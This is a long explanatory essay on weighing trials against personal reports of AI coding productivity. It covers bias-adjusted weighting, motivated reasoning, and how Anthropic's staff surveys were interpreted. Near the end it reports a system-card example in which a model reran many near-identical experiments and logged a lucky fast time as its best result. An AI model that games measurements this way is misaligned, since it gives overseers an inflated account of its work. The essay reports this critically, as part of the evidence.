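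Sharpe and colleagues suggested that patients outside the trial may have had worse therapy, for example from therapists who increased activity too fast. In that case the surveys and the trial could both be right. White and colleagues insist that therapists in the trials negotiated each increase with the patient, whereas NICE defined the therapy by its fixed steps. The 2025 paper argues from PACE's manual for therapists that the steps were fixed. Readers can check the manual themselves without having to trust either side.

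Nearly everyone in this dispute had something at stake. White's co-authors included several PACE investigators, but also Glasziou, who had no part in running the trial. Barry, Kelley and colleagues, a group made up of the guideline committee's chair, its vice-chair and NICE staff, replied in *NICE guideline on ME/CFS* that the critics had misread the guideline. Patients wanted doctors to take their illness seriously, and Sharpe and colleagues suspected that some patients rejected the trial because it seemed to imply that the illness was psychological, which the investigators had expressly denied.

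That may be true of some patients, but 60 is still less than 65. A reader could confirm from two published documents that the threshold was lowered, without having the illness or trusting anyone who did. The change undermines the published recovery rates, but it is not evidence for the separate claim that exercise therapy makes people worse.

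## How far should a personal report move an estimate?

Suppose a manager knows that tasks took 19% longer with AI in the 2025 trial, and then one of her programmers says AI halves the time his tasks take. Statisticians face a similar problem when they combine medical studies of uneven quality, and their methods give a rough idea of how far his report should move her estimate.

### Weighting a trial and a report

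*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) describes a method for combining such studies. Analysts first write down the exact question they want to answer. They then separate internal bias, which distorts a study's result for the people and setting it studied, from external bias, which arises when those people or that setting differ from the ones in the question. According to *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025), trials generally have little internal bias and a lot of external bias. The programmer's report has the opposite problem, because it comes from the right workplace but its number may be badly off.

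The manager wants to know how AI changes the time her team takes to do its usual tasks. If the programmer was thinking of work he does only because he has AI, he answered a different question, and no weighting can fix that. The calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio of time with AI to time without it, so no effect is 0, and halving and doubling the time are equally far from 0.

combined estimate = (A × trial + B × corrected report) ÷ (A + B)

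A = 1 ÷ (trial's variance + transfer variance)

B = 1 ÷ (report's variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a source with twice the standard deviation gets a quarter of the weight. The transfer variance allows for differences in people, tasks and tools between the trial and the manager's team. It is zero if her team is just like the developers in the trial. Villner and Bottai describe the same kind of weight for averaging studies from different settings.

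The manager has to correct the report for known bias before she weights it. *Adaptive Combination of Randomized and Observational Data* (2021) explains that weights like these reflect only how precise each source is, so a biased source will bias the average. The paper proposes estimating the bias from the disagreement between the two sources, and ignoring the biased one if they disagree too much. That wouldn't suit the manager, because AI may really have a different effect on her team.

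### A worked example

1. The trial's estimate is ln 1.19 = 0.174. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the interval from +2% to +39% gives a standard error of (ln 1.39 − ln 1.02) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.079.
2. The programmer's claim is ln 0.5 = −0.693.
3. Developers in the trial believed that their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when they really took 1.19 times as long. The gap is ln 1.19 − ln 0.80 = 0.397. Adding it to the programmer's claim gives −0.296, or 26% less time.
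4. Assume that a corrected report still has a standard deviation of 0.30. About two thirds of such reports would then be within a factor of 1.35 of the truth.

If the team is just like the trial's developers, the trial gets a weight of about 160 and the report about 11. The combined estimate is 0.143, which means tasks take 15% longer with AI. The report moves the manager's estimate by only four percentage points.

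Now suppose her team works on different projects with different tools, and assume a transfer standard deviation of 0.30 for the trial. The trial's weight falls to about 10, while the report's stays at 11. The combined estimate is −0.069, or 7% less time. But its 95% interval runs from 39% less time to 42% more, so the manager still doesn't know whether AI helps her team.

Both values of 0.30 are assumptions. Here is the combined estimate for other values:

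| Transfer standard deviation | Report's standard deviation 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7% | +15% | +18% |
| 0.15 | −9% | +6% | +15% |
| 0.30 | −19% | −7% | +8% |
| 0.50 | −23% | −16% | −2% |

The last row is not extreme. Besides their own trial, Becker and colleagues list two others that timed programmers on set tasks and found time savings of 56% and 21%. The three results have a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the log scale. Some of that spread is due to chance, and a manager whose team resembles the developers in Becker and colleagues' trial in most ways could reasonably choose a smaller value.

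Using a larger transfer variance also means assuming that the trial's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low for the new setting. That is a poor assumption when the direction of change is known, and AI tools have improved enormously since early 2025. Newer evidence is a better starting point. For the 47 new developers in its second trial, METR estimated a −4% change in completion time. Using that figure and its interval, with both standard deviations set to 0.30, the combined estimate is 16% less time. This probably still understates the time saved, because METR thought its estimate missed some of the benefit, and the tools have improved again since.

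### The borrowed correction

The correction of 0.397 comes from sixteen developers using early-2025 tools. Adding it to the log of the claimed time multiplies that time by about 1.49. If the manager had instead subtracted 39 percentage points from the claimed saving, the programmer's 50% would have become 11%, and the combined estimate for the different setting would have been 2% more time instead of 7% less.

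The correction also depends on the trial's result, so the two sources in the calculation aren't fully independent. If the true slowdown in the trial was only 2%, the developers' error was smaller, and the programmer's claim needs less correction. The combined estimate then becomes a 20% reduction in time.

Other experiments suggest quite different corrections. Yu and colleagues found a gap almost twice as large in their experiment on short tasks, but they compared one group's forecasts with another group's measured times. Copilot users in the 2022 trial by Peng and colleagues instead underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% when the measured saving was 56%. The table applies each gap to the programmer's claim, with both standard deviations set to 0.30 and the Copilot users' 35% treated as time saved.

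| Source of the correction | Gap on the log scale | Corrected claim | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | −50% | −24% |
| 2025 trial | +0.40 | −26% | −7% |
| Short tasks with a chatbot | +0.74 | +5% | +12% |
| 2022 Copilot trial | −0.38 | −66% | −38% |

The choice of correction affects this estimate more than anything else in the calculation. The 2025 trial is probably the best match for a programmer looking back on real work, but the three gaps differ so much that 0.30 seems too small for the uncertainty left after correction. With 0.60, the manager would estimate that tasks take 8% longer.

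In the Copilot trial, programmers who used the tool estimated an average gain of 35%, and so did the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration. If people give much the same answer whether or not they have used a tool, we can't learn much from their answers about what it did for them.

### Why many reports add less than they seem to

The manager might ask a hundred programmers instead of one. If their errors were independent, the standard deviation of their average would fall from 0.30 to 0.03, and their reports would outweigh any trial. But people who overestimate AI for the same reason err in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce that shared error.

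Suppose that 0.20 of the 0.30 is an error everyone shares. Variances add, so the part that differs from person to person has a standard deviation of √(0.30² − 0.20²) ≈ 0.22. For the average of *n* reports:

standard deviation = √(0.20² + 0.22² ÷ *n*)

The standard error of the reports' average is 0.30 for one report, 0.21 for ten and 0.20 for a hundred. A hundred such reports are only as informative as about 2.2 independent ones, and a million would be only as informative as 2.25.

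If a hundred programmers in the trial's own setting reported, on average, that AI halved their time, treating their errors as independent would give a combined estimate of 21% less time. Allowing for the error they share would give 12% more time. Turner and colleagues mention the same problem with medical studies. Their method doesn't account for the similar biases that similar studies tend to have, so they expect it to give weak studies too much weight.

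There are good reasons to expect people's reports to share an error. People may mistake saved effort for saved time, which would affect most users of a tool that makes work easier. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), a survey in which about 95% of participants reported a gain, warns of two other sources of error: optimism and the wish to give a socially acceptable answer. Among its 35 junior practitioners, 47% reported that AI cut an eight-hour task to four hours, and none reported no gain. The manager's programmer gave the same answer, so she may learn little from his report beyond what people usually say.

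The manager also applies the same correction to all hundred reports, so if today's users misjudge AI by less than the developers in the 2025 trial did, she will overcorrect every report by the same amount. Given the table of corrections, 0.20 looks optimistic for the shared part. She would learn more from a few people whose errors have different causes, such as a programmer who dislikes the tool or a colleague who timed the work.

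### Which reports get published

People are more likely to post about AI when it saved them a lot of time than when it saved them about 5%. Suppose AI makes no difference to a hundred people, but their estimates of its effect scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.30 on a natural-log scale. The most favourable estimate will, on average, be that AI cuts the time needed by 53%. If only that estimate reaches the manager, she will hear that AI halves the time, although the group on average reported no effect.

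Researchers can create the same problem by asking for successes. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked developers what AI let them do that they could not do before. One described finishing a 90-page document in two days instead of two weeks, and another described finishing a year's project in two months. These answers help show what is possible, but they can't be averaged to estimate the usual gain, because the developers had no reason to mention an ordinary week. Failures can be overrepresented too, since a story about an agent deleting somebody's files also spreads easily.

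This selection needs its own correction, separate from the one for misjudging time. The size of that correction depends on how many people kept quiet, which a reader usually can't know. It is much safer to choose whom to ask before hearing what they think. A report from the programmer at the next desk deserves more weight than an equally careful one that a million people have shared.

### What an explanation adds

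The programmer may also explain why AI helps his team when it slowed the developers in the trial. His explanation can raise or lower the trial's weight, because the transfer variance should reflect only differences that change the effect. Suppose the slowdown came mainly from repairing code that broke the conventions of old, strict projects. If his team's project is equally old and strict but in another programming language, it is close to the trial, and the manager might lower the transfer standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.10. The combined estimate would then change from 7% less time to 11% more. If his team is starting a new app, the same explanation would justify a larger transfer variance and give the trial less weight.

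Knowing only the general type of setting reduces the uncertainty modestly. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity, published between 2022 and 2025. The gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Setting accounted for about 36% of the variance between studies. If the same share applied here, knowing the setting would cut a transfer standard deviation of 0.30 to 0.24 (0.30 × √0.64). There were too few studies to rule out other causes of the differences between settings, such as the participants' experience.

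An explanation is more useful when it predicts which tasks or people gain most. Researchers can then estimate the effect in each subgroup of the trial and average the results according to the mix in the new setting. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) gives the general version, called the transport formula:

effect in the new setting = sum over subgroups of (share in the new setting × effect in the trial)

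In METR's second trial, for example, TFD estimated savings of 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. If 80% of a team's work is in the first group, its estimated savings are 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 11%, compared with 6% in the whole trial.

The formula works only if the effect within each subgroup is the same in both places. Its result also can't exceed the largest subgroup effect, so no mix of these tasks would produce a saving of more than 12%. A programmer who says he saves half his time must either be wrong or be doing work that the trial's subgroups don't represent.

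In the 2025 trial, AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. If the manager confirms that her team mostly does such tasks, she could replace the trial's +19% with zero, give it a standard error of about 0.14 because it comes from roughly a third of the tasks, and lower the transfer standard deviation to 0.20. The combined estimate is then 11% less time, which is closer to the programmer's report than before, even though the trial now has more weight. But the subgroups are small, so this is at most a reasonable guess.

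### Are the numbers invented?

The estimate of 7% less time is a guess, even though it comes from a formula, because the manager made up both standard deviations and borrowed the correction. Nobody should quote it as a finding.

People who don't write down how much weight they give each piece of evidence usually still make that judgement. Someone who dismisses the programmer's report has in effect given it a weight of zero, and someone who says the trial doesn't apply to real work has done the same to the trial. Turner and colleagues defend their method in this way. They reanalysed eight studies, only one of them a randomised trial, of an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to prevent an immune reaction that can harm later babies. The official appraisal had relied mainly on two of the studies and made no allowance for their biases, which is also a strong judgement.

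Turner and three co-authors instead went through each study and marked how large each bias might be. The adjustments moved the combined odds ratio only from 0.28 to 0.25, but almost tripled its variance. The injection still clearly worked. When they used each assessor's judgements separately, the four odds ratios ranged from 0.25 to 0.31, so the conclusion didn't depend on whose guesses were used. Four co-authors may well share the same mistakes, though. A later paper, *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, found that experts agreed more closely when they saw data on past biases before making their judgements. Closer agreement doesn't show that the experts were accurate, but the data gave them a starting point other than each other's opinions.

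The manager's conclusion is much more sensitive to these assumptions. With the report's standard deviation at 0.30, the combined estimate changes from slower to faster when the transfer standard deviation passes about 0.22. With both at 0.30, it changes back to slower if people's estimates are off by a factor of more than 1.7, compared with 1.49 in the 2025 trial. People who disagree about whether AI helps this team can therefore argue about how much the team differs from the trial's developers, or about how badly programmers misjudge their time. They could settle much of the second question by timing some work.

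The method can still be abused, since anyone can adjust a standard deviation until the answer looks right. Turner and colleagues recommend that assessors judge a study's relevance without knowing its results. The manager already knows the trial's result, but she could write down how much her team differs from the developers in the trial before she asks the programmer what he thinks.

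## How can a sound objection to a trial be told from motivated reasoning?

Someone who keeps adjusting her assumptions until a trial's result looks right may sincerely believe she is only being careful. Almost every trial has flaws, so she can reject any trial whose result she dislikes without saying anything false. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, often by pairing the same methods with different results and asking people to judge the methods.

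### Judging a method by its result

The best-known of these experiments was about the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, chose 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it, and gave each student two invented studies. One study found that the death penalty deterred murder and the other found that it did not. One followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. The students rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got the same pattern:

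| Who rated the studies | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, original | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, original | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, repeat | −0.6 | 2.3 |

After reading only a study's results, students on both sides said their views had moved in the direction of the evidence. They then read about the study's methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. After that, supporters of the death penalty said both studies had made them more favourable to it, and opponents said both had made them less favourable. Both groups seem to have used the details about methods to discount the unwelcome study.

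This apparent polarisation is less secure than the biased ratings, because it relies on people's reports of how their own opinions changed. Guess and Coppock point out that no replication has found the two sides moving apart when researchers measured opinions before and after. The original experiment also gave everyone the same mixed evidence, so it had no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against, both sides' opinions moved in the direction of the evidence they had read, which suggests that people can rate an unwelcome study poorly and still learn from it. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that mixed evidence makes some people more extreme, but infrequently.

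Scientists also judge methods by results. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) summarises an experiment in which Koehler (1993) sent a description of an invented telepathy study to 195 parapsychologists, who research claims of psychic powers, and 131 sceptics. Some versions had good methods, such as blind judges, and others had poor ones. The result either supported telepathy or didn't. Fewer than 40% of each group replied. Both groups rated studies higher when the results matched their beliefs. The sceptics did this somewhat more, though the difference was only marginally significant. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) found a similar bias among 75 journal reviewers who read manuscripts with identical procedures but different results.

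Believers can be more biased than sceptics. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2014), people who believed that violent video games have harmful effects gave a study that found an effect a rating 1.5 points higher than one that found none. Sceptics favoured the study that found none by 0.8 points.

People's wishes may also affect how long they keep looking for evidence. Ditto and Lopez (1992) told people that a strip of paper would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. Ditto and Lopez also had people judge a student's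 intelligence from a series of mostly unfavourable cards. People who liked the student turned over many more cards than people who disliked him. A programmer who reads a trial's appendix only when the result disappoints her is doing much the same.

### Wanting a conclusion and finding a reason

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people accept a conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wishes affect which memories and rules come to mind as they look for one. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures, and then feel that she has considered the evidence fairly. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", because the student doesn't realise that a different wish would have brought different evidence to mind.

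On this account, motivated reasoning can produce sound objections, since a sound objection is the best justification a person could find. A critic's wish for AI to be useful, or useless, therefore doesn't show that the criticism is wrong. The harm may come from the flaws that nobody looked for. Suppose four trials have welcome results, four have unwelcome ones, and half of each group have a serious flaw. A reader who checks only the unwelcome trials will correctly reject two of them. She'll be left with four trials on her side and two against, although the sound trials are evenly split.

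### Expecting a conclusion without wanting it

Kunda also described an older criticism that all such experiments could be explained without motives. People often have reasons to expect the conclusions they want, and it makes sense to be suspicious of a surprising result. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* gives the example of a 2011 experiment in which people supposedly sensed which of two curtains would hide an erotic picture. They were right 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A reader can suspect a mistake in that experiment without wanting the result to be false.

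Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize experiments that attach different results to the same method. Changing the result can change how much people expect it as well as how much they like it. A supporter of the death penalty probably expects it to deter murder, so a study that finds no deterrence is both unwelcome and surprising to her, and we can't tell from her low rating which of these made her doubt it. Edwards (1996) calls the pattern in the death-penalty ratings the "prior belief effect", a term that doesn't assume a motive.

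The same criticism applies to the saliva test, because people who feel healthy have some reason to doubt a strip that indicates illness. It is less convincing for the student's cards, because liking somebody is poor evidence that he is clever and so doesn't justify a longer search for signs of intelligence.

People may be reasoning well even when seeing the same evidence moves them further apart. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) give the example of Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is in the stronger position, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

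Jern and colleagues built a similar model of the death-penalty experiment. In the model, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only half the time if they are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. She then reads one study on each side. Two studies have a 50% chance of conflicting if the experts are wrong and an 18% chance if they are right, so Alice becomes more confident that the experts are wrong. Because she thinks they probably disagree with her, her confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob has the opposite beliefs about deterrence and the experts, and his confidence that the death penalty doesn't deter murder rises by the same amount.

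Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students reasoned like this, only that the results can't rule it out. When they chose the probabilities at random in models of this general kind, the beliefs of two people who started with different views moved apart in about 5% to 12% of cases. So reasonable people can diverge, but they usually don't. Jern and colleagues also count Koehler's paper among the evidence that people's reasoning can be consistent with the rules of probability.

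### How much suspicion is reasonable?

An example with invented numbers shows how far a surprising result should move someone who trusts AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that AI speeds people up and a 10% chance that it slows them down. She also thinks any trial has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. A sound trial would show a slowdown with probability 0.05 if the speed-up is real and 0.8 if the slowdown is real. A flawed trial would show one with probability 0.3 in either case.

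| What might be true | Chance beforehand | Chance of a slowdown result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up is real, trial is sound | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Speed-up is real, trial is flawed | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.054 |
| Slowdown is real, trial is sound | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.064 |
| Slowdown is real, trial is flawed | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

The products add up to 0.160. After the trial reports a slowdown, her new beliefs are:

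chance that the trial is flawed = (0.054 + 0.006) ÷ 0.160 = 37.5%

chance that AI speeds people up = (0.036 + 0.054) ÷ 0.160 ≈ 56%

The calculation nearly doubled her suspicion of the trial without taking her wishes into account, but it also lowered her confidence in AI from 90% to 56%. It is legitimate to suspect a trial because its result is surprising, as long as the result also lowers confidence in the original belief.

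She would be wrong to argue that the trial must be flawed because AI obviously helps, and that she can therefore remain 90% sure that AI helps. This counts her prior belief twice, first as a reason to doubt the trial and then as if the trial had not lowered it. Suppose she takes the 37.5% as her new starting chance of a flaw, goes back to being 90% sure of a speed-up, and repeats the calculation with the same trial result. She would then be 68% sure of a speed-up. Doing this again gives 78%, and further repetitions bring her almost back to 90%, though she has learned nothing new about the trial.

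To regain confidence honestly, she has to look for the flaw. If she finds something in the data that is twice as likely to appear in a flawed trial as in a sound one, the chance of a flaw rises to about 55%, and her belief in the speed-up rises to 65%. If she proves that the trial was flawed, her belief can return to 90%, because a flawed trial was equally likely to report a slowdown whether or not the speed-up was real.

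She can also check her own fairness before the result arrives. On her assumptions, the trial has an 84% chance of not finding a slowdown, which would raise her confidence to 96%, and a 16% chance of finding one, which would lower it to 56%. The weighted average is 90%, where she started. If she plans to accept good news but stay at 90% after bad news, the average is 95%, so she can predict before the trial starts that it will make her more confident on average. Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* that standard probability theory rules out predictable shifts like this whatever a person's background beliefs are, but disagrees with the theory on this point. Alice in the death-penalty model doesn't break this rule, because two studies against deterrence would have lowered her confidence.

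The reader should also ask where her 90% came from. If she is confident mainly because she feels faster with AI, the 2025 trial should lower her confidence further, because the developers in it also felt faster.

### Tests for an objection

Readers can't see a critic's motives, but one useful test is whether the critic would have raised the same objection to a welcome result. In Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. When a study finds that the minimum wage helps the economy, he asks for stronger statistical evidence. When the economists provide it, he objects that the study was only correlational. They then run a randomised trial across the countries of the world, and he worries that other teams left unfavourable results unpublished. Each objection is sensible, but the Czar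 declares the debate over when someone finds a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants that suggests the minimum wage makes things slightly worse.

Alexander calls a demand for rigour "isolated" when somebody makes it only where it suits them. He does not object to people who demand this much rigour of everything. He has seen isolated demands in medicine, where people excited by one study of a cancer cure dismiss twenty negative studies by listing possible errors that could equally have affected the study they favour.

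Under this test, a reader can scrutinise some trials more than others. In the worked example, the chance of a flaw was 37.5% after a slowdown and would have been 17% after a speed-up, so the reader had good reason to look harder at the slowdown. But once she finds a flaw, she should judge it equally serious whichever side it helps. If sixteen developers are too few to show that AI slows people down, they are also too few to show a speed-up of the same size.

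An objection is also more credible if the critic made it before the results came out. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgements to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Someone who says in advance that a trial needs participants with a year's experience can't have chosen that requirement to dismiss the result. Late objections can still be right, since some problems come to light only afterwards, such as the tasks that the LessWrong developer had held back from the 2025 trial. But they need more outside support, because the critic could have chosen from many possible complaints after seeing the result.

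A good objection also implies something that other people can check. The participants' own explanations could be checked when they implied where the slowdown should be larger. But the objection "they were using it wrong" can't be checked if the only sign of using AI correctly is getting faster.

Finally, the critic should be able to describe a result that would change her mind. In the worked example, if a second, equally good trial that shared none of the first one's flaws also found a slowdown, the reader's belief in a speed-up would fall from 56% to 16%. Someone who remains at 90% after two such trials needs to explain what a third would have to show to change their mind. An objection that fails some of these tests may still be true, but readers have less reason to accept it without checking it themselves.

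### Reactions to the 2025 trial

The software developer Orchard had spent a month coding intensively with AI when the trial came out, and he wrote that the result "directly contradicts my experience". His experience is very weak evidence against the trial, because the trial's participants had also felt faster. He also objected that sixteen developers was a small sample. The interval around the result already accounts for much of that problem, and it would be inconsistent to reject the trial for its small sample but trust his own case, which he admitted was a sample of one.

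Orchard's objection about the setting was much better. He had mostly been working on new projects and unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues had themselves said large speed-ups were possible. This objection is testable, and the trial's data partly support it, since the slowdown was larger on tasks developers knew well. He also reported that rambling chats with Cursor soon went wrong, whereas Claude Code did fairly well when he had it ask him questions and break the problem into parts before writing any code. A trial could test this by randomly assigning developers to one approach or the other.

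Orchard also said that he rarely waits for AI because he switches between several projects. This explains less, since the trial's developers spent little time waiting. He rightly concluded that it would be premature to dismiss AI tools because of one narrow study. But he gave no measurements of his own, so his post doesn't show that the tools were saving him time.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepted the headline result and credited AI's critics with having been right about it. He thought such a surprising finding was a reason to look for flaws, and he leaned towards inexperience with Cursor as the explanation. He then pointed out the best evidence against that explanation, which was that participants did not visibly improve with practice. He wanted a new trial with people who had used such tools full time for at least a few weeks. His objection came after the result,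 but it was specific, and the trial he proposed could have proved it wrong.

His conclusion is harder to judge. He called the result a meaningful update, yet said his estimate for ordinary cases had not changed much and that AI was still a huge help to most programmers. These views are compatible if the trial's setting was unusual. But he gave no figures, so nobody can tell whether he changed his mind by enough or counted his prior belief twice. He also argued that people's reports of their own productivity gains can't be trusted. If so, he needs other support for his view about most programmers, and the earlier trials of Copilot are better evidence for it than users' enthusiasm.

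Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, called the trial shocking. In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus (2025) wrote that the slowdown would be a serious blow to generative AI's main use "IF this is a general, replicable finding". He repeated METR's warnings that other developers and projects might benefit more and that the tools might soon improve. His condition could be tested, and METR's second trial did not replicate the slowdown but pointed towards a speed-up.

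Marcus was less careful about the size of the evidence. He mentioned the 245 tasks he had been told about, but not the number of developers or the confidence interval. A reader who would want those figures before accepting a surprising speed-up should want them here too. He also suggested that debugging code you didn't write can be hard, which fits what participants said about repairing AI code.

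A commenter on Marcus's post predicted that people would insist AI had saved them time, even if it hadn't helped others who "don't know how to use it". People would say this whether they were fooling themselves or AI had really helped them, so hearing it does little to show which is true. An accusation of bias needs to pass the same tests as an objection to a trial, and this one would be more informative if the commenter had predicted how people's claims would compare with measured times.

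Anyone who cites the 19% slowdown as evidence about the tools of 2026 has to assume that the effect has survived nearly two years of improvement in those tools. If somebody cited the 2022 Copilot trial to show that today's tools cut completion times by 56%, critics would rightly answer that the trial involved a different tool and one simple task. To be consistent, they should accept a similar objection to the slowdown, which also comes from old tools and an unusual setting.

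It is also inconsistent to reject METR's second trial because developers withheld tasks, and then rely on the first as though it had no such problem. Selection bias was probably worse in the second trial, which is a good reason to distrust its exact estimates, but that doesn't make the first trial's results any more current. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the first trial as too small while citing the second trial's −18%, which came from only ten developers, as a proven gain.

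*METR's developer productivity research* raises an objection that applies to both results. The trials timed individual open-source contributors, so neither result is much evidence about teams at companies. The post then argues that faster coding probably makes later stages of the process worse for most teams, citing a report by the software company CircleCI that found less code reaching production and more instability. This is a separate claim from AI slowing programmers down, and it needs its own evidence. Companies that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in other ways, so a reader who rejects programmers' reports for lack of a fair comparison should check whether CircleCI's figures had one.

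The post's author also doubts that anyone can still run an effective controlled experiment, because everyone now uses AI. If that were true of every design, no future trial could correct either the people who cite the slowdown or those who claim a large gain. METR's November 2026 pilot avoided part of the problem by comparing a newer model with an older one. People who think AI has stopped becoming more useful can therefore at least say how large a speed-up between models would change their minds.

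## How have AI safety researchers weighed insiders' claims?

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Outsiders can't run trials of unreleased models, so at first only the company's employees know how useful a new model is. AI safety researchers care most about employees' reports of how much the models speed up AI research, because a large speed-up would mean each generation of models helps build the next one sooner.

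Forecasts are sensitive to such reports. In April 2026, Redwood Research published a guess that AI would be able to take over coding at AI companies in about four years and match their human researchers in about five. Good evidence that Anthropic's staff were working four times as fast at everything would have shortened those estimates to about 1.3 and 2.5 years.

Employees have reasons to give high estimates. They are proud of what they have built, they may own shares, and their company sells the tools in question. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was preparing what could be the biggest share offering ever. But Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold in its safety rules, so an employee who doesn't want extra scrutiny or delay has a reason to give a low estimate. Outsiders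 therefore can't tell from these incentives alone whether to adjust insiders' estimates up or down.

### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents reported, on average, using its model Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. If the gains came only from the work in which they used Claude, that work became about 85% more productive in 2025 and 71% more productive the year before. Most of the reported growth in productivity would then have come from using Claude more often.

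Anthropic compared the survey answers with its records. Code changes merged per engineer per day had risen by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. This is roughly consistent with the survey, but it is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company over the same period could have contributed.

The company also cited the 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated their gains. It argued that its staff don't use AI for the kinds of work it did badly in the trial, such as tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge. That could explain a real gain, but the trial's developers could also choose when to use AI, and they often chose badly.

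Some employees reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up its code. People who only wanted to promote the product would have had little reason to mention this.

Later surveys appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe how it tested them.

| Who estimated, and when | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
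|---|---|
| 132 staff, August 2025 | 1.5x on average |
| Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | median 2x, mean above 3x |
| 16 staff using Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Technical staff using Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | geometric mean about 4x |

The models improved over this period, but the rows cover different groups and use different averages, so they don't form a trend line. A geometric mean reduces the influence of very high answers without removing it. If three people answer 2x, 2x and 16x, their ordinary mean is 6.7x and their geometric mean is 4x.

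### How Anthropic read its own figure

Anthropic took the 4x figure seriously in its system card for Mythos Preview, calling it consistent with its own experience of the model. But it estimated that the model made overall AI progress less than twice as fast, partly because testing promising ideas at scale takes computing power, which doesn't increase when staff work faster.

The rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores had sped up before Mythos Preview. The new rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on where Anthropic placed the change. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had made those advances without much help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could share least, because the details would reveal its research.

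Employees had also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed them up, each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified. Claims about particular discoveries can be checked against the record, unlike the "4x" figure. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had credited to the model.

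In one of the card's examples, an employee asked Mythos Preview to make a piece of code run faster. At the end, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, and recorded an unusually fast measurement as a new best. Someone who saw only the best time would have credited the model with an improvement that was partly luck.

### Does the 2025 trial discredit the surveys?

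Contributors to an AI safety forum argued about the figures for Opus 4.5. One didn't believe them, because the 2025 trial had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps. This contributor would have been surprised by a true gain above 50%. Another replied that many of the trial's developers were new to Cursor, that the model they used had worked poorly in it, and that programmers had since learned much more about working with AI. Anthropic presumably also taught its staff good habits.

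The sceptic answered that these differences weaken the conclusion that AI isn't useful, but not the conclusion that people overestimate how useful it is. The distinction is sound because better tools can raise the true gain without making people better at judging it.

Applying the trial participants' error to Anthropic's staff is much harder to justify, partly because the result depends on the method. Correcting a claim of 4x by the ratio between the trial's real and believed times gives 2.7x, while correcting it by the gap of 39 percentage points gives 1.6x. Both methods also assume that the staff were estimating how long a fixed list of tasks takes, and Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity.

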